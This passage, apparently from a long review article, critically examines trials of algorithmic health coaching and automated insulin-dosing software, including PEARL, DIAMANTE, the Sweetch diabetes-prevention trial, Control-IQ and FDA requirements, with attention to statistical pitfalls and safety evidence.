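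Prompting without learning had little effect. Random messages added 63 steps at month 2, indistinguishable from zero, and tailoring by questionnaire did no better than random choice. Lee and colleagues found one reason in users' comments. The survey group got many messages about physical opportunity, which often assumed that there were pavements or stairs nearby. A questionnaire filled in on day one also can't detect obstacles that arise later, such as a late meeting.

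The control group received no study messages, but its steps also rose, by 390 a day in the first month. The trial ran from late winter into summer, and people who answer an invitation about step counts probably already intend to walk more. The learned group's steps rose by 676 a day. A company that compared only that group's steps before and after would have credited the algorithm with the full 676, more than twice the 286-step difference between the groups.

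Several features of the trial make even the smaller figure uncertain. The analysis covers only 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled, although the preprint and the published paper both report 68%. (The published version does correct a table in which the preprint had baseline steps about 1,600 too high.) Of the people left out, 1,522 had withdrawn and 1,511 had recorded fewer than seven days of at least 500 steps in some month. Most of the other 2,719 were presumably found to be ineligible, for instance because their trackers showed more than 8,000 steps a day before the study.

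Excluding people based on what their trackers recorded before the trial doesn't bias the comparison, because the prompts can't have affected those data. Excluding people who later stopped wearing the tracker is riskier. If the messages irritated some users into taking the device off, the analysis would include only those who didn't mind them. The team kept 59% of the learned group and 55% of the control group. Its test showed that the data were not missing completely at random, so it added a sensitivity analysis that filled in the missing values statistically.

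It is also unclear how often the learned group got a learned message. The paper defines ε as the probability of choosing at random and sets it at 0.7 or 0.8, but then states that a lower ε means more random choice, which contradicts the definition. If the definition is correct, the algorithm's preferred message went out on only 20% to 30% of days, plus days when a random draw happened to match it, and the trial understates what the algorithm could do. If the later statement is correct, the preferred message went out on 70% to 80% of days. The learned group got 10% more messages about ability than the random group and 7% more in the afternoon. Such small differences would fit the definition, but they are not conclusive, because choices that differ between individuals can average out across the group.

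The personalization was also less responsive than the phrase "just in time" suggests. The three features that most influenced the algorithm's choices were the user's pre-study step pattern, weight and age, none of which changed from day to day. The most influential changing feature was the previous day's step count. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had little influence.

The algorithm pools everyone's data, so one person's walking affects the messages other people receive. Standard formulas treat participants as independent, so they tend to understate the uncertainty in results for the group whose messages the algorithm chooses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their model of steps over the whole study, which estimates an advantage of 208 steps over no prompts (P = 0.002), and they call that result exploratory.

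The participants' opinions are weaker evidence still. Among those who answered an exit survey, 37% of the learned group rated the messages' customization favourably, compared with 27% of the random group. But 11% of the control group, which had received no messages, also did, and 49% of the control group would have recommended the messages to a friend.

### Smaller and looser tests of learned prompts

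DIAMANTE, a trial in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, found a much larger benefit from using a learning algorithm to choose messages. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, followed English and Spanish speakers, recruited through public clinics in San Francisco and online, for 24 weeks between 2020 and 2022. The control group got a weekly text asking about mood. The other two groups also got daily texts about their step counts and motivation, which software chose at random for one group and with a learning algorithm for the other. Steps rose by 19% (606 steps) in the algorithm group, against 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the control group.

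These figures come from 168 people, 53 of them in the learned group, although the plan called for 276. The researchers recruited 195 people but left out 27 because they had not installed the app, had deleted it at once, or had sent too little usable data. The pandemic stopped clinic recruitment for months. Participants' own phones counted their steps, so the counts miss any walk taken without the phone. The statistical model gives each person their own starting level but assumes one trend for everyone in a group. This tends to make the confidence interval too narrow, and the published interval is very narrow for 53 people (2.5 to 4.8 extra steps with each passing day).

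The learned group also got more texts. Both groups' options included "no message", which random choice picked for 20% of feedback slots and 24% of motivational ones, and the algorithm for only 6% and 9%. The learned group got about 1.85 texts a day against the random group's 1.56, or nearly 50 more over the 24 weeks. Some of the apparent benefit of choosing well could therefore come from texting more. However, the random group did no better than the control group despite getting daily texts, more than 200 in all, instead of weekly ones, which counts against this explanation.

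The advantage of learning also changed differently over time in the two trials, shrinking between the first and second months in PEARL but growing steadily for 24 weeks in DIAMANTE. The participants were very different, and learning may help people with diabetes and depression, as in DIAMANTE, more than Fitbit owners, as in PEARL. But PEARL had almost 40 times as many people in its learned group, so its smaller estimate is the safer guide to what an ordinary consumer should expect.

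DIAMANTE's researchers later used the same three-group design in a mental health trial. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, randomized 1,121 adults to 60 days of texts chosen by an algorithm, texts chosen at random, or texts that only asked about mood. Depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24% across all three groups, with no significant differences between them. Without the control group, these declines could have been mistaken for an effect of personalized texting.

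The largest comparison comes from Singapore, where the government's Healthy 365 app sent one nudge a day for 12 weeks in 2023 to people in a national walking programme. *Co-Pilot for Health* (Chiam, Lim and colleagues, 2024) compared 84,764 people who got nudges with 84,903 who didn't. CueZen, the company whose system picks the nudges, drew the nudged group at random from active participants. It then chose controls from the remaining participants to match the nudged group on age, sex, phone and previous activity, instead of randomizing everyone between two groups. The groups had almost the same step count in the week before the nudges began, which is reassuring.

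People who got nudges recorded 2.2% more steps, 3,829 a day compared with 3,747. The 6.17% given first in the abstract applies only to the 7,436 people (9% of the nudged group) who were in the walking programme but not in its sister programme on nutrition.

Even the 82 extra steps may not all reflect extra walking. Tracker data reached the app only when the user opened the app, so the app undercounted the steps of people who seldom opened it. Notifications get people to open apps, and one nudge told users to sync their trackers, so a nudge could raise someone's recorded steps without making them walk further. Chiam and colleagues acknowledge the incomplete data as a limitation but don't estimate its effect on the result.

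The paper also claims a dose response. People who opened three or more nudges averaged 4,445 steps a day, and people who opened none averaged 2,491. But the control group, which received no nudges, averaged 3,747. If opening nudges caused the difference, then receiving nudges and ignoring them would have reduced people's activity by more than 1,200 steps a day, which is implausible. People who open health notifications are more active to begin with, and their trackers sync more often. The study also had no group that received randomly chosen nudges, so it can't show whether CueZen's algorithm was better than random selection. Five of the six authors work for CueZen or own shares in it.

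### An automated diabetes programme against human coaches

All of these trials measure steps or mood and last six months at most. The strongest trial of an automated coach on a clinical outcome ran for a year and compared the software with human coaching. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomized 368 adults in Maryland and Pennsylvania who were overweight or obese and had prediabetes (blood glucose above normal but below the threshold for diabetes). The participants' median age was 58, and 71% were women.

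One group got a Bluetooth scale and a referral to an app called Sweetch. The trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), describes how the app works. It automatically collects steps, sleep, location and calendar entries, and the user logs meals. From these data the app infers what stands in the user's way. An overfull calendar, for instance, suggests a lack of opportunity. The app then sends a matching message, and a reinforcement-learning engine adjusts later messages based on how the user responds. Users can switch the notifications off but can't change how often they arrive.

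The researchers referred the other group to a diabetes prevention programme with human coaches, of the kind that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recognizes. These programmes have at least 16 group sessions in the first six months and six more in the next six months. Participants went to one of four remote programmes, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). The researchers did not encourage anyone to take part after the referral.

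To count as a success, a participant had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the past few months, below 6.5% throughout and reach at least one of these goals at 12 months:

- a weight loss of at least 5%
- a weight loss of at least 4%, plus at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week
- a fall in HbA1c of at least 0.2 percentage points

| | Automated (183 people) | Human coaches (185 people) |
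|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Reached the composite goal | 31.7% (58) | 31.9% (59) |

### How non-inferiority works

In an ordinary trial, researchers start by assuming that two treatments are equal and look for evidence that they differ. Failing to find a difference proves little, because a small enough trial will almost never find one. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers start by assuming that the new treatment is worse by at least a margin fixed beforehand, and the data must rule that out.

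The test uses the lowest plausible value of the difference in success rates:

$$L=(\hat p_A-\hat p_H)-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{\hat p_H(1-\hat p_H)}{n_H}}$$

Here $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_H$ are the success rates with the automated and human programmes, and $n_A$ and $n_H$ are the group sizes. The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% confidence limit, because the only concern is that the app might be worse. The difference is −0.2 percentage points and the square root is 4.9 points, so $L$ is −8.2 points. This is above the margin of −15 points, so the app met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority.

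The size of the margin matters as much as the result. Abusamaan and colleagues calculated that they needed 138 people per group if half of each group succeeded, and raised the number to 184 to allow for dropouts. They expected the true success rate to be lower, perhaps 30% to 40%, but used 50% because it requires the largest sample. That was prudent for the sample size, but a fixed margin is more generous when the success rate is lower. Fifteen points is less than a third of 50% and almost half of 32%, so the margin would allow for an app that helped 17 people in a hundred when human coaches helped 32.

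The trial ruled out a shortfall of more than 8.2 points, or about a quarter of the human coaches' successes, which was well within the required margin. The app would also have passed with a margin of 10 points, but not with one of 5. The trial's best estimate is that the app was as good as human coaching, but it established only that the app was probably not much worse.

### The missing untreated group

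Every participant in this trial was offered a programme, which is common when an effective treatment exists, but it means the trial shows benefit only if the human-led programmes worked for these participants. If neither programme had any effect and 32% of each group would have met the goal anyway, a trial of this size would still have met the criterion for non-inferiority more than nine times in ten.

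There is good evidence that human coaching works in general. The original Diabetes Prevention Program study found that participants were 58% less likely to develop type 2 diabetes, and Abusamaan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which similar programmes cut the risk by 41% compared with usual care. But in the Sweetch trial, one person in six never started the human-led programme and about half didn't finish it, which would have limited its effect.

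Low attendance also makes non-inferiority easier to show. If everyone in both groups ignored their programme, the groups would do equally well. Analysing people by assigned group is the cautious choice in an ordinary trial, because dropouts make a real benefit look smaller, but in a non-inferiority trial dropouts can hide a real disadvantage. The protocol therefore also specified an analysis of people who completed their programme.

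The composite goal was also fairly easy to reach by chance, because it required HbA1c to fall by only 0.2 points and the trial's coordinators measured HbA1c with finger-prick devices. If the change between two readings had a standard deviation of 0.2 points in people whose glucose hadn't changed (an invented figure), about 16% of them would appear to have improved enough. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes a trial that randomized people with prediabetes to usual care or to *Alive-PD*, an automated programme with personalized weekly goals. After six months, HbA1c had fallen by 0.26 points with the programme and by 0.18 with usual care, so the average person who got no coaching nearly reached the Sweetch trial's threshold.

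*Alive-PD* offers some support for automated coaching. The difference in HbA1c was small but statistically significant, and fasting glucose fell by 7.4 mg/dL with the programme and by 2.2 mg/dL without it. The trial tested a different product for half as long, so it can't make up for what the Sweetch trial lacks, but its results make it less plausible that automated programmes have no effect.

The physical activity requirement was probably lenient too. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (2026), a later analysis of 151 people in the automated group, reports a median of 250 minutes of activity a week at the start of the trial. More than half therefore exceeded the 150-minute threshold before the app sent its first message. Under the protocol, only bouts of ten minutes or longer were to count, which would lower the median. Weight loss is the most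 reliable part of the composite, since coordinators weighed participants on a medical scale. Mathioudakis and colleagues report that the results were consistent across the composite's components.

An untreated group would have cost more and meant telling a third of the volunteers that they would get nothing for a year. A waiting list is one compromise, since those volunteers would get the programme later. Until someone runs a trial with an untreated or waiting-list group, the Sweetch result is most useful to a doctor who has already decided to refer a patient and is choosing between an app and a class.

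### Starting, finishing and changing the programme

The app's clearest advantage is that more people started it. Someone who gets an app can begin within days, without fitting a weekly session into their schedule. The trial may understate this advantage, because the researchers paid for the human-led programmes and stopped randomizing people whenever no new class was due within 30 days. Outside a trial, a patient might wait longer for one and have to pay.

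The completion figures are harder to compare because attending a class and opening an app in a given week involve very different amounts of coaching. Completing a human-led programme meant attending at least eight sessions in the first six months and staying for at least nine months. Completing the app programme meant having at least eight weeks of engagement in the first six months and still using the app at least nine months after installing it.

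More people started and completed the automated programme, but no more of them reached the goal. The trial provides no evidence that the higher completion rate improved health.

Participants did not all test the same version of the app, either. Sweetch Health, the maker, could update it during the trial, and added nutrition tracking and a library of educational content. Participants joined at different times, so some spent most of their year using a version that others hardly saw. The trial's result is an average over these versions, so it can't be attributed to a particular design.

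The US National Institutes of Health funded the trial, and Sweetch Health and the human-led programmes were paid for their services. As of 2026, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, had found 11 studies of AI programmes for people at risk of diabetes, of which this was the only randomized trial. *Alive-PD* was also randomized, so such counts depend heavily on what reviewers class as AI. Two of the other studies were small and mostly examined whether people used chatbots and found them useful. The clinical evidence for AI-run diabetes prevention therefore comes largely from comparing one product with one kind of human programme.

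### Engagement as a confounded measure

The engagement analysis of the Sweetch trial found that the most active users did best, a pattern that makers of health apps often report. It divided the 151 participants into three equal groups by the number of days they opened the app during the first 11 months (median 98). The odds of reaching the composite goal were 2.59 times as high in the top third (more than 175 days) as in the bottom third (49 days or fewer), with a confidence interval from 1.11 to 6.01. If 25% of the bottom third had reached the goal, for example, this odds ratio would imply that about 46% of the top third did.

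Frequent users of a coaching app may reach their health goals more often than other users even if the app is useless, so this pattern doesn't show that getting people to open the app more often would make them healthier. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 keen people each have a 50% chance of reaching the goal and 100 reluctant people each have a 20% chance, whatever app they use. If 80 of the keen people and 20 of the reluctant ones open the app often, we would expect 44% of the frequent users to reach the goal, compared with 26% of the others.

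| | Keen | Reluctant | Total reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 frequent users | 80, of whom 40 succeed | 20, of whom 4 succeed | 44% |
| 100 infrequent users | 20, of whom 10 succeed | 80, of whom 16 succeed | 26% |

The odds ratio is 2.2, close to the one in the trial, although the app has no effect. Motivation drives both app use and success, and so confounds the link between them.

Weight change can also affect engagement, because someone who has lost weight may enjoy opening an app that graphs it, while someone who has gained weight may stop looking. The researchers acknowledge both problems and don't claim that engagement caused the improvement. They defined engagement only after the trial, when the company gave them its usage data. They adjusted for weight, HbA1c and activity at the start, but not for age or motivation. The median age was 65 among heavy users and 52 among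 light users, which undermines the assumption that older people won't use a health app.

More use was not consistently associated with better health. The middle third of users did no better than the bottom third on any outcome. Heavy use was linked to more weight loss and to passing the 0.2-point threshold for HbA1c, but not to more physical activity or a larger average change in HbA1c. Testing whether engagement helps would require randomizing it, for instance by sending a random half of users extra encouragement to open the app.

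The participants' ratings of individual features show more about what the software contributed. Half of the 128 survey respondents said that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, and about 46% said the same of weight and activity tracking. Only 29% said so of the push notifications, the feature that uses the app's learning algorithm. The researchers conclude that the contribution of AI-driven personalization remains uncertain. People may not notice what influences them, so the ratings don't prove that the notifications failed. But together with the small and fading gap between learned and random messages in PEARL, the ratings suggest that an app with a good scale and a graph but no learning algorithm might have done nearly as well.

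A separate study from the same trial looked at whether patients prefer an app or a person. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* reports that patients still value their relationships with human coaches, and that more social accountability and interaction could narrow the gap. Sweetch already has competitions and a leaderboard, but the most common opinion of both in the engagement study was neutral, and a leaderboard does not replace a coach who notices when someone misses a class.

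Patients can prefer a human coach and do equally well without one. Someone may miss having a coach and still lose 5% of their weight with an app, while someone else may love the idea of a coach but never find time for the sessions. It therefore makes sense to offer both and ask patients which one they would actually use.

### Zero harms in a small trial

Under the Sweetch protocol, participants would report problems to the trial's coordinators, usually at a scheduled visit, and the coordinators would grade each one from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). The principal investigator would judge whether a life-threatening event was related to the programme. If five severe events were "probably related" to it, the investigator would have to alert the ethics board, an independent safety board and the funder. Abusamaan and colleagues considered the study low-risk and expected no harm directly attributable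 to taking part.

Suppose that this held, and none of the 183 people in the automated group suffered a serious harm because of the app. That would sound like proof of safety, but the true rate of harm could still be substantial. If each user has a probability $p$ of serious harm, the chance that $n$ users all escape it is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that the clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

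$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 183 people, the limit is about 1.6%, or one user in 60.

Johns Hopkins Medicine puts the number of US adults with prediabetes at 97.6 million. If 1% of them used the app and 1.6% of those users were seriously harmed, that would be about 16,000 people. The real rate is probably far lower, since the app's advice is mostly to walk and eat better, but the trial is too small to confirm this.

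Larger trials lower the upper limit on the rate of harm only if researchers check for harm. If researchers had asked all 3,403 people in PEARL's learned group about injuries and none had reported any, the limit would have been about 0.09%. Step counts can't replace that question, because a sprained ankle and a week in bed with flu can cause the same drop in steps. Ruling out a harm that affects one user in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people with no cases.

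The rule also works only for events that someone can attribute to the software. Among 183 people with a median age of 58, some will fall, get chest pain or develop a bad knee within a year even without an app. For common problems like these, the useful figure is the difference between the groups, and detecting a modest rise in knee pain takes far more than 368 people.

The trial also excluded many of the people a weight-loss coach is most likely to harm. People could not take part if they were pregnant or had an eating disorder, unstable heart disease, a pacemaker, a major psychiatric disorder or dementia. Even if no participant was harmed, the trial would not show how the same messages affect someone with anorexia who downloads the app on their own.

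## Trials in which the software sets or changes an insulin dose

Too much insulin can kill within hours, so researchers testing closed-loop software that changes insulin doses have to look for harm as carefully as they look for benefit. Their trials cover three degrees of automation: pumps that adjust the dose automatically, programs that propose changes for a doctor to approve, and a voice assistant that tells patients how much to inject under rules their prescriber chose.

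### Pumps that adjust the dose themselves

An insulin pump delivers a slow background flow (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses) for meals or to bring down high glucose. An automated system links the pump to a glucose sensor under the skin and lets software control part of the delivery. Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. According to Innolitics' *DEN190034*, a consultancy's summary of the FDA filing, the system raises, lowers or stops the basal flow to match the prediction, and can add a bolus when glucose is heading above a set threshold. Prediction matters because insulin keeps working for hours, so a controller that used only the current reading would keep adding insulin when glucose was already falling from a peak.

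The dose calculation has limits and fallbacks. Innolitics' *SmartAdjust technology* describes how Insulet's rival system, Omnipod 5, recalculates the dose every five minutes and aims for a glucose target that the user sets between 110 and 150 mg/dL. A user about to exercise, when the body needs less insulin, can switch to a mode that cuts delivery and aims for 150 mg/dL. If the pump receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it gives no more than the preprogrammed basal dose until a valid reading arrives. Users of most commercial systems still have to announce meals.

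Two randomized trials tested Control-IQ, an automated insulin delivery system. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared it with a glucose sensor and an ordinary pump in people aged 14 to 71. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) compared it with participants' usual insulin plus a glucose sensor. Both trials assigned two people to Control-IQ for every one in the control group. The target glucose range was 70 to 180 mg/dL.

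| | Type 1 diabetes | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 168 | 319 |
| Length | 26 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Time in range, automated | 61% rising to 71% | 48% rising to 64% |
| Time in range, control | 59%, unchanged | 51% rising to 52% |
| Difference in HbA1c at the end | −0.33 points | −0.6 points |
| People with a severe low | None in either group | One, in the automated group |

In the type 1 trial, the automated group gained 2.6 hours a day in range and had lower average glucose, while also spending 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL. The software did best in the early morning, when patients are usually asleep and a coach that works by persuasion cannot help them. At 5 a.m. the median patient was in range 89% of the time with the software and 62% without it.

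Neither group had any severe lows, meaning episodes in which the person needs help because of altered consciousness, so the trial gives no evidence that automation prevents them. Their absence is also only limited reassurance about safety. Six of the 112 people in the automated group had had a severe low in the year before the trial, so about three in six months would have been typical. Zero among 112 people is still compatible with a true rate of 2.6% per half year. Brown and colleagues also mention a 12-week trial of a different algorithm in which the automated group had five severe lows.

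The automated group reported 17 adverse events and the control group reported 2, a wide gap even though the automated group was twice as large. Most were episodes of high glucose that the investigators traced to failures of the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin under the skin. One such failure led to ketoacidosis. Brown and colleagues suspect that stricter reporting for an experimental device explains the gap. Ketone tests support this, since readings were high on 0.07% of days in the automated group and 0.15% in the control group.

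A software error also surfaced in March 2019, during the trial. In some cases it stopped insulin delivery for up to several hours or caused a wrong bolus when delivery restarted. The researchers suspended the automation for the 33 patients affected, who ran their pumps by hand for a median of 14 days until they received an update at home. Nobody was seriously harmed. The researchers kept those weeks in the analysis, so the 71% includes time when the automation was off.

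Automated insulin delivery is newer in type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared Control-IQ+ for adults with the condition in February 2025, according to Healio's *Automated insulin delivery provides range of glycemic benefits in type 2 diabetes* (2025). In the randomized trial by Kudva and colleagues, HbA1c fell by 0.9 points in the automated group and by 0.3 in the control group. A trial with no control group, such as *Automated Insulin Delivery in Adults With Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), can't show how much of the improvement came from the automation. Tandem paid for the randomized trial, which lasted only 13 weeks, though people may wear the device for decades. A commentary summarized in the American College of Physicians' *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) accepts the benefit but warns that the technology will require attention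 and problem solving when something goes wrong.

Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled 10 randomized trials with 786 participants and found a larger gain in time in range, 22 percentage points. The 14-point gain that Kudva and colleagues found is probably the safer guide for an outpatient because their trial was large. Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery*, note that studies in this group are few and often small.

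Some of those small trials tested systems that need no meal announcements. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes one in 26 people on dialysis, whose glucose was in range 53% of the time with the system and 38% with conventional insulin. One person had a severe glucose low during the automated period while the algorithm was not running, so the fallback needs testing as much as the algorithm does. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* sets out a planned trial that would follow 224 adults for 26 weeks and test whether time spent with low glucose is no worse than with standard insulin.

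### Dose changes that a doctor approves

The ADVICE4U trial tested the DreaMed Advisor Pro software in 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes and insulin pumps. The software reads pump, meal and sensor data and recommends changes to basal, meal or correction doses, or to habits such as the timing of a dose. The University of Ljubljana's *Important discovery in diabetes treatment* reports that a doctor approved each set of recommendations remotely. The patient then got a text message and typed the new values into the pump. In the comparison group, doctors at specialist diabetes centres worked out the changes themselves. Both groups got adjustments every three weeks for six months.

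Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020) reports that the software group spent 50.2% of the time in range and the physician group 51.6%, which met the trial's test for non-inferiority. The software group spent 1.3% of the time below 54 mg/dL and the physician group 1.0%. The physician group had two severe lows and one case of ketoacidosis, and the software group had none. If those were three different patients, chance alone would put all three in the same group about one time in four, so these events are not evidence that the software was safer.

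Both groups were out of range half the time, though, and the physicians may not have helped much. In the NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020), HbA1c fell over the trial by 0.19 points in the physician group, with a confidence interval that includes no change, and by 0.32 points in the software group. The trial of the Sweetch app had the same weakness. Also, NextDREAM tested the software together with an approving doctor, so the result doesn't carry over to the software alone. A charity funded the trial through DreaMed, the software's maker, and *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* notes that the algorithm's details are not fully public.

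There is also no single correct dose to check such software against. Nimri, Oron and Muller found in *Adjustment of Insulin Pump Settings in Type 1 Diabetes Management* that physicians differed considerably in the changes they recommended, and that the software's advice was similar to theirs. Agreement with physicians is therefore a loose standard, and patients' glucose levels after the change are a better one.

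Other trials of dosing advice have had mixed results. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found only two multicentre randomized trials of decision support in type 1 diabetes, ADVICE4U and a three-month trial by Bisio and colleagues in people who inject their insulin. The Bisio trial found no significant difference in time in range. A newer trial, *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, gave 84 adults either an app with weekly dose recommendations or a plain dose calculator for 12 weeks. The app lowered HbA1c by 0.40 points more than the calculator, but the confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.75, and a difference of 0.05 would be trivial.

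*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* compared software with senior endocrinologists in 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Patients whose doctors used the software spent 76.4% of the time with their glucose in the target range, against 73.6% with the endocrinologists' own dosing. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, add that the trial lasted five days and that doctors adopted 98.9% of the recommendations. That acceptance rate could mean either that the advice was nearly always good or that the doctors hardly checked it.

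### A voice assistant that follows the prescriber's protocol

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports a Stanford trial in which doctors did not make the individual dosing decisions. The participants had type 2 diabetes and needed to start or adjust a once-daily injection of basal insulin. Finding the right dose takes many small adjustments, but clinics often see patients only every three to six months.

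Each patient's clinician first chose a protocol on a web page, with a starting dose, a fasting glucose target, a maximum dose and rules for changing the dose. Every day the patient spent about two minutes telling an Amazon smart speaker their glucose and recent insulin, and the assistant applied the protocol and told them the next dose. Under an invented protocol, for example, three mornings averaging 170 mg/dL might raise a dose of 20 units to 22, and a single reading of 62 mg/dL might cut it to 18. Artificial intelligence was used only for the conversation. The dosing rules were fixed, so the same inputs always gave the same dose.

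| After 8 weeks | Voice assistant (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached the glucose goal | 81% | 25% |
| Change in fasting glucose | −46 mg/dL | +23 mg/dL |
| Dose changes per person | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin taken as instructed, from logs | 83% | 50% |
| Lows, none severe | 11 | 10 |

The assistant adjusted doses more than four times as often as the clinics did, which probably explains most of these large differences. In ADVICE4U, where both groups got adjustments on the same schedule, the software had no clear advantage. Software may help mainly because it is available every day, rather than because it chooses better doses.

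The trial is too small to support firm conclusions. The researchers screened 330 people and randomized 39, but the analysis excludes seven who did not complete enrolment. Patients reported their own data, so low recorded adherence in the usual-care group could reflect missed insulin doses or missed log entries. That group's fasting glucose also rose, which accounts for a third of the difference between the groups. No severe hypoglycaemia occurred among 16 people, but the true rate over eight weeks could still be as high as 17%.

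No large trial has yet confirmed the result. Rodrigues and colleagues searched up to July 2026 and found seven randomized trials of AI-assisted insulin management of any kind, including conversational assistants. They criticized the evidence for small samples and short follow-up. The most similar system is d-Nav, which adjusts outpatients' doses based on glucose patterns. According to *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care*, it controlled glucose better than standard care did.

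Letting a language model choose the dose would be a different experiment. Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, entered the records of 60 women with gestational diabetes into ChatGPT and asked for a starting regimen. On average, it recommended 13.3 more units a day than the clinicians had prescribed. No patient took those doses, and the comparison doesn't prove the clinicians right, but a starting dose that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low.

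### What the FDA requires of an insulin controller

The FDA created a class for automated glycemic controllers when it authorized Control-IQ in December 2019. The conditions for the class, called special controls, are in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), codified at 21 CFR 862.1356.

- Clinical data must represent the people and situations the device is for. If the FDA thinks it necessary, the maker must also collect data after launch to find rare harms.
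- A human-factors study must show that intended users can operate the device safely.
- Therapy must stay safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when contact resumes.
- The controller must record its commands and the confirmations it receives, as well as malfunctions, alarms, users' acknowledgements and lost connections.
- The maker must have a training plan for users and health professionals, which may cover when not to use the device.
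- The label must give the rates of severe lows and ketoacidosis seen in the clinical study, and name any group for whom the device is unsafe.

The controller may normally use readings only from glucose sensors that meet the FDA's accuracy rule. But the regulation sets no minimum time in range and no maximum rate of severe hypoglycemia. It repeatedly requires what is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so how strict it is depends on the agency's review.

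The FDA's review can also accept weaker evidence than a new randomized trial. Innolitics' *K250798* summarizes a 2025 filing for Control-IQ+ in which Tandem compared a 1.7% rate of severe low blood sugar with a 6.1% rate in a registry of people with type 1 diabetes. A review of published studies supported the system's use in type 2 diabetes and in children aged two to five. MobiHealthNews quotes an FDA warning that wrong calculations and delays in delivery "can still occur" after the agency has assessed a system.

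### Which requirements suit a coach that only persuades

The event log needs little change for automated coaching. It would store each message with the user's response and the reading, inference and software version behind the message, at little cost.

The requirement to behave safely when data are lost also applies to coaching software, though the safe action there is usually to send nothing. The software needs equal care when data return. The faulty bolus in the Control-IQ trial came when delivery restarted, and a coach could make a similar mistake after a watch has gone unworn for three days, by treating the gap as inactivity and telling the user to make up the missed steps.

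Restricting inputs to approved sensors would not work for coaching, because no binding standard exists for consumer sleep or stress scores. Makers could instead state which devices they tested and have the software ignore data from others. Formal training is too much to ask of someone who downloads a walking app. The list of people who should not use the product is more useful, because an app can turn it into a few questions before the first message. Secure pairing with a pump has no equivalent when no machine carries out the command.

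Clinical data are the hardest requirement to transfer, and lower risk is only part of the reason. For 90% power, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{21}{d^2}$$

people in each group, where $d$ is the expected effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Brown and colleagues expected a gain of 7.5 points with a standard deviation of 12, so $d$ was 0.625 and 54 people per group would do. (They planned for 123 in all because their groups were unequal, and then recruited 168 to assess safety better.) A coach that shifts its outcome by a tenth of a standard deviation needs 2,100 per group. Insulin software has the better evidence partly because its effects are large and the glucose sensor measures them within days.

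### Whether the freedom to decline is protection enough

Advocates of lighter standards can point out that users are free to ignore a coach, and that one bad prompt seldom does lasting damage. When harm is slow, users also have time to notice it and stop. Strict standards also have drawbacks, because people go without help while a maker gathers evidence. In the Stanford trial, the patients without the assistant had worse glucose after eight weeks than at the start. A cheap walking app might never reach the market if it had to meet the requirements for an insulin pump.

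The freedom to decline protects people only if they can tell good advice from bad. Someone advised to stand up knows whether their knee hurts, but someone told to inject 24 units can't check the dose without redoing the calculation, and the patients at Stanford mostly followed the assistant's instructions. If hospital doctors adopted 98.9% of a program's recommendations, patients at home are unlikely to be more sceptical. Runners have similar difficulty checking a readiness score that recommends rest, although the stakes are far lower.

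Harm that develops slowly can also be harder to detect. A glucose sensor detects low glucose within minutes, and the patient, the clinic and the manufacturer may all learn of it, but a fitness watch has no sensor that detects when a user develops an eating disorder after months of praise for weight loss, or puts off seeing a doctor because the coaching software sounded reassuring.

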